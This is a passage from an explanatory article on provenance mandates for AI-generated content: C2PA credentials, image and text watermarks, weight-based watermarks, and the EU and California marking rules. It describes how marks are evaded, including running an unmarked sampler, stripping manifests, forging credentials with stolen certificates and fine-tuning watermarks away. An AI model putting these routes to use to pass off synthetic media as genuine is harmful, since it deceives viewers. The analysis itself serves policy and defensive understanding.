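# Can provenance mandates work when open-weight generators cannot be compelled?

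## What is a provenance mandate, and whom does it bind?

A provenance mandate is a legal or platform rule that requires digital content to carry, keep or show machine-readable information about its origin. Provenance here means which camera or program produced a file, when, and what people or software did to it afterwards. The European Union and California, among others, now require certain companies to mark what their AI systems produce. A company that offers its model only through a closed API can comply by marking each output before the customer receives it, because the model runs on the company's own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model and decide whether its output carries a mark.

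Marking relies mainly on two techniques, a signed record attached to the file and a watermark hidden in the content. The leading standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. The coalition, which dates from 2021, calls these records Content Credentials. Wersényi and Koech (2026), in *Content Credentials*, trace the standard to two 2019 projects, one at Adobe for creators who wanted to claim authorship of their work and one at Microsoft and the BBC to counter disinformation in the news.

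### One image, from generator to viewer

Suppose someone asks a commercial image service for a picture of a flooded street. Before the file leaves the server, the company's software builds a manifest, which is the technical name for a single Content Credential. A manifest has three parts (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, for instance that a generative model created it. A claim gathers the assertions into one structure, and a claim signature seals the claim.

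Every manifest must contain an assertion that ties the record to this particular file. The software runs the file's bytes, x, through a hash function H such as SHA-256, which returns a fixed-length number, h = H(x). Altering a single pixel changes h, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second picture with the same h. The claim c refers to the assertions, including h, so it covers the file as well as the statements about it. The company computes a signature s = Sign(k, c) with a private key k that only it holds, and embeds the whole package in the image file. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that s came from k without learning k. The software can also add a time stamp from an independent authority. Without one, the record stops validating when the signing certificate expires.

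When the picture reaches a viewer whose software reads Content Credentials, the software checks it. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study. The software looks for a signed manifest in the file, verifies the signature, and checks the signer's certificate against a trust list. It then hashes the file it received, x′, and compares H(x′) with the h in the record.

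The trust list matters because anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign a file with them. A verified signature proves only that the holder of some key made it. A certificate links the key to a known product or company, and a certificate authority vouches for that link. Web browsers rely on such authorities to recognise a bank's site, and C2PA keeps its own list of them. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists the results a public checking tool can return. "Trusted" means an intact record from a signer on the list, while "Valid" means an intact record whose signer may not be on it. "No Content Credentials found" covers both files that never had a record and files that lost one.

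Passing the check shows who signed the statements in a record and that nobody has altered them since, which is less than many viewers will assume. C2PA disclaims any judgement about whether the statements are true. The software also does not examine the picture for traces of AI. IPTC (2026), the standards body of the news industry, says that C2PA does not detect deepfakes, because the software only reads what a creator or publisher put there. The signer is normally a tool, so a news agency that wants its own name on a photograph has to add a second signature, with a separate certificate.

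The reliability of a signed provenance record depends largely on where the signing happens. In a data centre, the company controls both the key and the program that writes the record. On a personal computer, the owner has administrator rights and can modify that program or get another one to use the key, even if the hardware prevents anyone from copying the key out. Young and colleagues expect signing on such machines to produce AI content with no record, and non-AI content with a record that marks it as synthetic. They consider the problem more tractable on phones, whose operating systems can detect tampering by the owner. People who run open-weight models on their own machines have the same control, so they can leave out the marking step.

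### Why a watermark goes in as well

The signed record is stored in the file alongside the picture data, so it is easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without it. Social platforms resize and re-compress uploads, which changes the bytes, breaks the match with h and often discards the record.

A watermark is a signal in the pixels, sound or words themselves. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the one Google applies to its AI-generated images. One neural network, the encoder, adds a pattern to a finished image through changes too small for people to notice. Another, the decoder, examines any image it receives and returns a score for the presence of the pattern. During training, the developers expose both networks to common alterations so that the pattern survives them.

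The decoder returns a score, so someone has to choose the threshold for a detection. Gowal and colleagues tested the version they offer to outside partners at a threshold where roughly one unmarked picture in a thousand would set off a false alarm. At that setting, the decoder found the mark in 99.98% of marked pictures after everyday changes to colour, quality and geometry. Seven rival models detected between 66% and 91%. The test did not include a skilled attacker trying to erase the mark. Publishing a watermark decoder helps such an attacker check whether an erasure has worked, whereas publishing the public key for a signature does no harm. IPTC notes that, for this reason, Adobe's TrustMark, a watermark with an open specification, protects only against accidental loss.

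A watermark also holds very little data. The SynthID version in the test carries 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which is enough for an identifier but far too little for a manifest. C2PA gets around this by using the watermark as a lookup key. The generator stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and hides the manifest's identifier in the picture. If the manifest is later stripped from the picture, a checker can still read the identifier and fetch the stored copy. Google combines watermarks and manifests in its Gemini images, and OpenAI has announced that it will add SynthID to its own Content Credentials.

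The pairing gives less certainty once a platform has re-compressed a picture. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (hashes that stay similar for similar pictures, which a checker compares with a database). They judged that 20 of them justify high confidence, and all 20 depend on an exact match between the file and the hash in the signed record. Re-compression breaks that match, though the watermark may still lead to the right record. Young and colleagues advise companies to consider showing such results only to forensic investigators, not to the general public. This seems stricter than necessary for a plain statement that a picture came from an AI model, since a re-compressed AI picture is still an AI picture. It makes more sense when the question is what somebody changed.

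### AI disclosures and authenticity credentials

The same file format can carry both AI disclosures and authenticity credentials. An AI disclosure is a mark indicating that AI made or altered the content. An authenticity credential is a signature by a camera, publisher or person attesting to where the content came from. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a camera that records details about itself, hashes the photograph and signs the result as it saves the file. Inside the manifest, an AI disclosure and a camera's credential can look much alike, with a field for the type of source to tell them apart. Someone who wants a fake to pass as a photograph would want to avoid the AI disclosure and obtain the authenticity credential.

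Avoiding disclosure takes only an unmarked file, and a generator that never writes marks can produce thousands of them. A false credential, however, needs a signature from a key that checkers trust. Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could get one by generating a picture, stripping its manifest and watermark, taking a screen capture, and signing the capture with a certificate stolen from somebody's device, along with an assertion that a camera captured the scene. The fake passes checks until someone reports the theft and the maintainers of the trust list revoke the certificate. Revocation can't help when nobody applied a disclosure in the first place.

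Other deceivers want an AI disclosure to appear on someone else's picture. In another scenario from the same study, the attacker uses an AI editing tool to change a trivial patch of a genuine photograph, and the tool truthfully records that AI modified the image. A platform that reduces this record to a short "AI" label discredits a real photograph. The authors recommend showing viewers which region changed, along with a thumbnail of the original.

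### Where a rule can take hold

A provenance mandate could bind several parties between the training of a model and the moment somebody sees a picture. California's AI Transparency Act, in Young and colleagues' summary, covers four of them: providers of generators, platforms that host generators, large online platforms and makers of recording devices. The table adds the person who publishes the picture and the inference provider, a company that runs models (often other developers' open-weight ones) on its servers for customers.

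| Party | What a rule can ask for | Reach when the model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Build marking into the model or the software released with it | Ends at the download; users can change what they run |
| Inference provider | Mark every output it serves | Full, for outputs from its own servers |
| Model hosting platform | Refuse or remove models that do not mark | Covers what the site offers, but not copies already taken |
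| Person who publishes | Disclose the use of AI and leave marks in place | Full in principle, if someone can identify the person and prove the use of AI |
| Social platform | Read, keep and display marks | Covers any upload that still has a mark to read |
| Camera maker | Offer signing at the moment of capture | None over AI output; helps real photographs prove their origin |

Regulators can therefore still reach some uses of open-weight models. When a customer uses one through an inference provider, a company stands between the model and the output, much as it does with a closed API. When people run the weights themselves, no company does. Young and colleagues state that malicious content from open-source models will carry no disclosures. They fall back on AI detectors as the main defence against it, but warn that no detector is fully reliable.

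A social platform sees the pictures people generate at home but finds no mark in them. It can act on that absence only by adopting default distrust, a rule of labelling, down-ranking or refusing content without a valid signature. The rule can be as mild as a label reading "origin unknown" or as severe as a newsroom or an insurer rejecting every unsigned photograph.

C2PA's publications give different answers on whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" and adds that it does not intend a two-tier system in which unsigned media are universally less trusted. In its July 2026 deployment guidance, it tells organisations to treat content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously. IPTC goes further and hopes that the absence of C2PA metadata will one day be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy. Wersényi and Koech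 describe distrust of unsigned media as a shift in the burden of proof from the consumer of content to its producer, and they warn that it could penalise creators who have legitimate reasons not to sign. Young and colleagues raise the case of citizens who film atrocities without access to any formal provenance tool.

### Three kinds of user

What a mandate achieves depends on who is using the generator, and three kinds of user matter for the rest of this subject.

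Users who don't want to mislead anyone about where a picture came from leave its provenance marks in place. But they still publish a lot of unsigned material, because some own older cameras, some run open-weight models at home for privacy or to save money, and some have good reason to stay anonymous.

The careless user does not think about where content came from. Such a user might generate a picture of a flooded street as a joke, post it, and not notice when strangers take it for news. Careless users leave in place any mark the tool applies, though a screenshot may remove it by accident. They also will not add a mark themselves if the tool does not apply one.

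A determined deceiver will strip the mark, switch to a generator that writes none, or try to forge a credential. Young and colleagues expect states and organised criminals to be able to defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. A determined deceiver does not need that level of skill, however, because running a generator that never marks its output is easier than erasing a good watermark.

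A mandate on closed services and inference providers reaches careless users through the default settings of tools they already use, so they don't have to decide anything. Determined deceivers can avoid it by running the weights themselves. Distrusting unmarked images by default would affect the deceivers' pictures, but it would affect an honest person's unsigned photograph just as much. The central question is whether marks can cover enough of what careless people make to be worth having, even though deceivers leave their own output unmarked, and whether that coverage would last if unmarked tools became as convenient. A related question is whether anyone can act against the deceivers' unmarked output without harming honest people.

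## Why can some generators not be made to mark their output?

A generator consists of trained weights, which are a large file of numbers, and software that uses them to turn a user's request into text, sound or a picture. A mark can be added during sampling or after generation, or built into the weights. A law can ensure that output is marked only if it can be enforced against whoever controls the step where the mark is added. For an open-weight model, this depends on where each copy runs.

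### Where a mark goes in

Image marks are usually added after generation. In the flooded-street example, separate programs attached the signed record and the watermark after the model finished the picture. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes using both marks on pictures from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. Since July 2026 the company has also watermarked supported audio.

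Text needs a different approach because people copy words without the file that contains them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each position, the weights give a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a short program called the sampler draws one at random. Anthropic marks the text of its Claude models at this step. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a random number normally settles a choice such as "overcast" or "grey". The watermarking sampler instead computes that number from a secret key and the few words before it. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether a passage follows it.

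A developer can also put the mark in the weights, by altering or retraining them so that the model's output probabilities favour a secret pattern. Any ordinary sampler will then produce marked output. *Beyond Watermarks* (2024), an essay from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, lists two ways to do this for pictures. The developer can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or mark the data the model learns from.

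| Where the mark goes in | Closed API | Open model on a host's servers | Local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation | The model's owner controls it | The inference provider controls it | The user controls it |
| During sampling | The model's owner controls it | The inference provider controls it | The user controls it |
| In the weights | The model's owner controls it | The developer sets it before release; the provider can change it | The developer sets it before release; the user can change it |

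The owner of a closed model controls every step and decides which outputs to mark. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI has been more selective. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's API customers have to opt in, while ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU was to carry the mark within weeks. A regulator who disagrees with a company's choice can at least order the company to change it.

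### The same weights, with and without the key

A simplified text watermark shows why control of the sampler matters. It follows a common scheme that *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes as background to its own.

A secret key splits the vocabulary into two equal halves, one labelled green. The split changes at each position depending on the preceding words, so no fixed set of unusually frequent words reveals the pattern. The sampler then raises the odds of drawing a green word. If the green half would otherwise have a probability of ½ at every position, multiplying its odds by 1.86 raises that probability to 0.65.

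Someone who writes 200 words without the key will use about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.07. The sampler with the key will use about 130. To test a passage of n words, the detector counts the green words, G, and computes how far the count lies above chance:

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4) = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Chance produces a score this high in fewer than one passage in 50,000.

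If someone else runs the same weights with an ordinary sampler, which has no key, it draws green words about half the time and z comes out near 0. The two copies of the model are identical and write equally well. Only the program that picks the words differs, and whoever runs the model chooses that program. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) formally describes a watermarking sampler as drawing from f(p, k), where p is the model's probability distribution for the next token and k is the key. A user who holds the weights can compute p and draw from it directly.

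Real schemes are subtler. Anthropic uses SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that changes only the source of the randomness instead of favouring one half of the vocabulary. As the machine-learning writer Raschka summarises it, the key and recent words produce a seed, which produces a score for each candidate word, and the scores steer the choice. This still happens in the sampler, so the user of a local copy can leave it out just as easily.

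The example also shows why short texts are hard to classify. With 65% green words, z grows as 0.3√n, so a 50-word passage scores only about 2.1. Predictable text is even harder to classify. In Anthropic's example, a sentence naming Newton's *Principia* can only continue with "Mathematica", so a watermark cannot affect the choice of that word. Rijo reports that OpenAI's text watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. In the simplified scheme, that rate corresponds to a threshold of z = 2.33, which nearly all marked 200-word passages would pass. Detection is presumably worse in real prose because the sampler has little choice for many of the words. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

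### Hosted copies and local copies

An inference provider that serves an open-weight model runs its own sampler and can use a watermarking key there, as Anthropic does with Claude. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) compares the watermark to a setting that the provider can switch on or off for each prompt. Providers also do not have to invent the technique. The technology news site InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has released its text watermark as open-source code for the software of Hugging Face, a large model hosting platform.

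A rule therefore has to address the host. Hof points out that regulating the company that released a model does not determine what happens when another company runs it. Finding all the hosts is difficult. Hof compared two public lists of inference providers, from Artificial Analysis and OpenRouter, and found that only about half the entries overlapped and that both lists missed some smaller companies. Hof could not establish the total number of hosts but thinks it is likely in the hundreds. That is a lot of companies to supervise, though many industries with safety rules have more.

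People who run the weights themselves also choose the software. They could install Google's free watermark, but nobody outside can tell whether they have done so or make them keep it. The same is true of image models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, a single line of source code separated marked from unmarked output in Stable Diffusion, perhaps the most popular image model in 2024. Someone who rents a processor from a cloud company and loads the weights onto it has the same control as someone running them on a gaming PC, because the cloud company supplies the machine and the customer picks the sampler.

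Regulators also cannot compel some hosts because of where they are located. The EU's marking duty applies to providers that serve its market, so a foreign host may be covered but still ignore the duty if it has no office or assets that a regulator could reach. The Council on Foreign Relations essay predicts that unmarked models will stay available everywhere for this reason, even if some countries require marks.

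The generators that a mandate cannot compel are thus those run locally or by hosts beyond a regulator's reach. "Open-weight" is a poor name for them, because it also covers models run by hosts that obey the law and leaves out closed services in places where nobody enforces a mandate. Open weights do make local use and out-of-reach hosting much easier, since a person who wants to run an unmarked service no longer has to train a model first.

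### A hundred hosts, a hundred keys

Even if every host complied, texts would still be hard to check. Hof imagines a hundred companies that serve the same open model, each marking its output with its own key. A detector with one company's key finds only that company's mark, so a reader checking a suspicious post would have to try a hundred detectors. Anthropic says its own detector likewise cannot recognise text from another AI, even if that AI also uses a watermark.

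False alarms accumulate as a text is checked against more detectors. If each of 100 detectors wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text, and the errors are independent, a human-written passage has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of setting off at least one. Independence is a fair approximation when the keys are unrelated. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested three models with separate watermarks and found that each detector flagged between 0.4% and 1.3% of the text from the other two models, about the false-alarm rate they had aimed for.

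To bring the combined false-alarm rate back to 1%, each detector would have to limit its false alarms to one in 10,000 unmarked passages. In the simplified scheme, this raises the threshold from z = 2.33 to 3.72, so a typical marked passage needs about 150 words to reach it instead of the 60 needed with a single detector. Most social media posts would be too short, though long articles could still be detected.

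Hof describes three remedies in the EU's code of practice on marking. Providers could route each query to the relevant detectors, add a readable signpost that names the right detector, or set up a shared detection service. A signpost would spare readers the search, but it works only while it stays attached to the content. A shared service would suit readers best, but it would have to correct for the accumulating errors and protect access to many companies' keys.

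The key needs protection because it can create a text watermark as well as detect one. Hof explains that a person with a leaked key could put the mark on human writing, or work out how little of an AI text to change before the mark disappears. After a leak, the presence or absence of a mark would be weak evidence of whether a text came from that provider. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) point out in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that keeping detectors private requires each company to run secure systems for keys, thresholds and access. A single key for all hosts would make checking simple, but a leak at the least careful host would make the mark unreliable for everyone.

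Putting the marking step and its key in the software people download does not make marking reliable in local use. A watermark key in a public download is public from the first day. A program that signs records would have to carry the private key, so everyone who installed it would hold that key or could make the program use it, and could then sign false records in the developer's name. If the maintainers of the trust list revoked the certificate in response, honest users of the same program would also lose their valid signatures. Giving each installation its own key limits the damage from a single theft but does not stop owners from modifying the program on their own machines.

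### Watermarks in the weights

Building the mark into the model's weights avoids part of this problem. Hosts and users don't have to cooperate, because ordinary sampling produces the mark, and the developer can use one detector for the output of every host that runs the model unchanged. Researchers have worked on such marks for language models since about 2024 and have made clear progress on detection, but less on durability.

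One early approach trains a model to imitate another model whose sampler adds a watermark. Xue and colleagues found that the imitator learns the watermark pattern only partly, while the detector still tests for the original. Their method, OpenMark, trains the model and a small detector network together, so that the pattern takes a form the model can learn.

Another approach, GaussMark, needs no training. It adds random noise of size σ to a chosen group of d weights and uses that noise as the key. A larger σ or d makes the mark easier to detect but moves the model further from its original behaviour. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) proves that the expected shift, measured as the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions, is at most Cσ²d for some constant C. It then improves on GaussMark by adding a little noise and training the model with the mark's detection score as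 a reward. A second training term penalises text that is poor compared with human writing or a stronger model's output. Using the original model for this comparison would have pulled the weights back towards their original values and weakened the mark.

Bakshi and colleagues change only the last layer, the matrix U that turns the model's internal state h into a score for each token. They replace Uh with (U + ΔW)h, where ΔW selects one of a fixed set of green lists based on the meaning of the text so far and raises the scores of the tokens on that list. Paraphrases tend to get the same list because they have similar meanings, which helps the mark survive rewording.

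On unmodified models, these marks are now nearly as detectable as those added by a sampler. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, MarkTune's detector caught 96% of 200-token passages from Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. SynthID's text watermark caught 99% in the same test, and GaussMark 79%. Bakshi and colleagues report near-perfect detection on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Their detector compares how probable a text is under the marked and unmarked versions of the model. Typical values on unmarked text vary with the source, so a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on news articles may give a different rate on other writing.

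### How long they last, and what they cost

People who download a model often change it before they use it. Gloaguen and colleagues noted that Hugging Face held almost 200,000 models by early 2025, and that sharing edited versions is one of the main uses of open weights. They therefore tested five weight-based marks on Llama-2-7B after the most common kinds of change. Neither compressing the model to fit on smaller hardware nor removing up to half of its weights did much damage to the marks. The compression result is encouraging because many people run compressed copies at home.

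Further training weakened the watermarks far more. Before it, the detectors caught between 81% and 99% of passages at a 5% false-alarm rate. After 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text, they caught between 9% and 48%, while random guessing would have caught 5%. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that no existing watermark was truly durable.

The watermark fades when a model is trained further on ordinary text, because that text lacks the watermark's pattern and draws the model back towards normal word choices. When Xue and colleagues trained a marked model further on raw text, detection collapsed, but it held up when they used marked text instead. A hobbyist who adapts a model to write better recipes may therefore weaken its watermark without knowing that it had one.

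Later methods slow the loss. On Llama-3-8B, OpenMark's detector caught 99% of watermarked passages at a 5% false-alarm rate before further training, 70% after 300 steps on mathematics problems, and 37% after 1,500. The best earlier method in the comparison fell to 48% after 300 steps and 23% after 1,500. MarkTune's watermark kept substantial detection power after 1,500 steps, but Zhao and colleagues used an easier test, fine-tuning with LoRA, which takes less compute and makes a much more limited change to the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues had found that GaussMark's detection rate after 500 steps on web text was 86% with LoRA but 48% with full fine-tuning.

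Detection also depends on what people ask the modified model to write. Bakshi and colleagues trained their marked Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, a common step in turning a raw model into a chat assistant. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector still caught every news-style passage but only 70% of the model's answers to instructions. The lower figure is more relevant to public use, since most people use a chat assistant by giving it instructions.

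Training a model on more marked text helps its watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues gave a small GPT-2 model about nine billion tokens of watermark training, against the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection was 84%, compared with 73% for the usual amount. They warn that scaling this up to current models would be expensive and that the gain is often not enough to withstand prolonged fine-tuning. The main experiments in all four studies used models of at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

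Watermarking reduces the quality of plain text modestly. Researchers usually measure the loss by perplexity, which is lower when the text is easier for a reference model to predict. MarkTune raised perplexity from 4.92 to 5.04 on Qwen3-4B, and OpenMark raised it from 3.6 to 4.2 on Llama-3-8B. OpenMark also lowered accuracy on four reasoning tests by at most 0.43 percentage points. The loss was larger when Xue and colleagues put their watermark into an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps and uses tools. The agent's accuracy fell by 8.4% relative to the unmarked version. Developers who compete on such tasks may be reluctant to accept that loss.

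Xue and colleagues offer one demonstration for images, on an older generator trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The detector caught 90% of images at a 1% false-alarm rate, and image quality fell by 4.6% on a standard measure.

These results show that a developer has some influence over local use, mainly among careless users who run an official release unmodified or compressed. That influence weakens as people adapt the model and share their versions, and a determined deceiver can choose another model. A law could require developers to add such marks before release, and the EU's code has its own provisions on this. If the law also required the marks to survive every later change, it would in effect restrict how others may adapt open models. The Council on Foreign Relations essay objects to marking mandates for all models on this ground.

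Bakshi and colleagues' scheme also requires the developer to keep the original, unmarked weights private, because comparing them with the marked weights would reveal the pattern. They state that it cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public. This rules out the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models used in these tests, since anyone can still download the unmarked versions.

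## What do the laws ask of those who publish, host or run open models?

EU law requires providers of AI systems to mark their output, so a developer who publishes only a model's weights does not have to mark anything. California law covers anyone who produces a generator that people in the state can use, and from 1 January 2027 it will also apply to sites that offer models for download. Neither law requires much of a private person who downloads a model and runs it at home.

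### Systems and models in EU law

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text. They must give the output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. They must tell their audience when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

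The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are meant to guide the authorities that enforce the Act, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers whose generators were on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to make them comply with the marking duty. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

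A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under their own name. This includes individuals and people who charge nothing. Providers outside the EU are covered if people use their system's output in the EU, but incidental or unforeseeable use alone does not trigger the duty.

The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. Someone who releases a complete image generator under an open-source licence therefore has the same marking duty as a company that sells one. According to the Commission, Article 50 does not cover models, data, software or tools offered for others to build into a system, unless they amount to a system themselves. The Commission still encourages model developers to add marks, because this would make compliance easier for companies that build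 on their models.

An inference provider that offers an image generator in the EU under its own name must therefore mark the pictures, even if another company trained the model and published it without a mark. A company that retrains someone else's generator and offers the result under its own name also becomes a provider. A download that combines weights with a short program for running them is harder to classify. A package that produces pictures once installed looks like a system, and a file of weights alone looks like a component, but a court could classify them differently.

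People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no labelling duty. The Commission applies this exemption even to individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. But anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional.

The exemption covers only the user. In one of the Commission's examples, a person who makes deepfakes for a family Christmas card does not have to label them, but the provider of the generator must still mark them. If the user runs a bare model at home, however, there may be no provider with a duty to mark.

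Social platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks, but Article 50 does not oblige them to. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, separately requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as AI-generated disinformation, and marks can help them do so.

### The EU's code of practice

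Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent chairs drafted and the Commission published in June. Signing the code is voluntary and is not conclusive proof of compliance. But regulators will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, while providers that don't sign must justify their own methods and can expect more requests for information.

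Signatories mark pictures, sound, video, and text in files such as PDFs with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The drafters chose this combination because no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements. Signatories can switch to a single technique later if they prove that it performs at least as well.

Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, and very short text needs no mark. Signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, even though detection is less reliable at that length than in longer passages. They may limit access to the text detector to verified experts, including journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. An ordinary reader may therefore be unable to check whether a post came from a chatbot, even if the post carries a watermark.

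Detection is free, except that signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who use an expensive detector very heavily. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, using one of the three remedies Hof described or a comparable one.

Three parts of the Code of Practice deal with open models or local use. One requires signatories to protect the private keys that sign metadata, except where the setting does not allow it. The Code gives local deployment as an example of such a setting. Signatories covered by the exception must still write signed metadata and add a watermark. The provider of a downloadable generator could therefore ship it with a signing key inside, despite the risk of forged records. Viewers could still learn from the metadata that a careless user's picture came from an AI tool.

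The second part, on marks in the model itself, encourages model developers to add watermarks and make them easy for other companies to use. The code uses "will" for mandatory measures and "encouraged" for voluntary ones, so a developer who publishes only a model does not have to use the weight-based methods that researchers have been testing. Developers still have some commercial reason to use them, because if a developer signs the code for its model, companies that build systems on the model can rely on its watermark, detector and test results. Those companies remain responsible for their own output.

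The third concerns people who remove marks. Signatories must prohibit the deliberate removal of metadata marks in their terms of use or documentation. For open-source systems and models, they only have to tell users in the documentation that leaving marks in place is good practice, and they need not change the licence. They are not responsible if someone ignores the notice. Signatories also promise not to offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to get around marks, but this does not stop non-signatories from publishing watermark removers.

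### California's rules for producers, licensees and hosts

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, extended it in 2025 with AB 853, and rewrote much of it in 2026 with SB 1000. SB 1000 took effect on 30 September, weeks after the original act began to apply, according to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's marking duty covers images, video and audio but not text, so an open-weight language model that produces only text may be subject to marking duties in the EU but not in California.

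The original act applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) removes that threshold and defines a "covered provider" as anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. According to a Senate analysis on the same page, the change is meant to extend the disclosure duty to people who download and modify open-source systems. The bill's author argued that adding provenance marks is cheap compared with developing a model. That argument is more convincing for a large developer than for someone who has quickly adapted an existing model.

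Covered providers must include a latent disclosure, meaning a machine-readable mark that viewers do not normally see. The mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also follow widely recognised industry standards and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Covered providers must also offer a free tool for detecting these disclosures, though they can direct users to someone else's compatible tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for a covered provider.

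A provider that licenses its system to others must tell each licensee about the duties in the act when it grants the licence. If the provider later learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to terminate the licence or send the licensee a notice. A licensee who receives a notice must restore compliance or stop using and distributing the system, including any copies, and report back within 96 hours. If the licensee does not report back, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must inform California's Attorney General.

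A week can therefore pass between the provider's discovery and the missed deadline that brings in the state. The procedure also depends on somebody making that discovery, since under SB 1000 providers do not have to monitor or investigate their licensees. It is best suited to a company that openly advertises a version of a model without its watermark, and is unlikely to affect an anonymous person who deletes the marking step at home.

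The 2025 amendments, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), impose a duty on model hosting platforms. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers source code or model weights for download may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures. When the legislature passed this rule, the disclosures were compulsory only for systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the hosts' duty now also covers small projects that a hobbyist may have uploaded and forgotten.

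Because the rule applies only to hosts that act "knowingly", they do not have to test every upload, but a detailed complaint about a particular model would presumably give them the necessary knowledge. The likely penalty is uncertain because SB 1000 counts each day as a new violation for covered providers, large online platforms and camera makers, but does not mention model hosts in that clause. A host that leaves one offending model online might face a single $5,000 penalty or a larger sum, depending on how a court counts violations. Hosts may still remove doubtful models as a precaution, because keeping a free model online earns them little and a lawsuit would be expensive.

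From the same date, AB 853 also requires large online platforms (those with more than two million monthly users) to look for provenance data that follows established standards, show users whether any is available and let them inspect it. Platforms may not knowingly strip this data if keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option of a latent disclosure and switch it on by default.

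### The dispute over open-source licences

Open-source developers came to dispute the bill's licence procedure more than any other part. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis for legislators, describes the original rule. Providers had to require licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to mark its output, and had to revoke the licence of anyone they knew had removed that ability. The June draft of SB 1000 still required providers to terminate the licence and gave them 72 hours to do so.

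GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, campaigned against this rule with Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. They objected that standard open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, which lets developers build on each other's work knowing they will not lose permission to use it. A publisher that had to withdraw permission from one user could not use such a licence, and everyone who built on its model would face some uncertainty. The coalition proposed that California follow the EU code and accept a notice in the documentation. It also argued that revoking licences was unnecessary because the law already applied directly to people who modify and deploy AI systems.

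That last argument is much stronger now that the user threshold has been removed. A licensee who removes the marking from a generator and offers it to the public becomes a covered provider, however small the audience. The licence procedure still adds something when a licensee uses the altered generator only in private, because that licensee is not a covered provider.

Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, disputed the coalition's account of open-source licensing. Kühn wrote for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit organisation that supports free software, and made several arguments:

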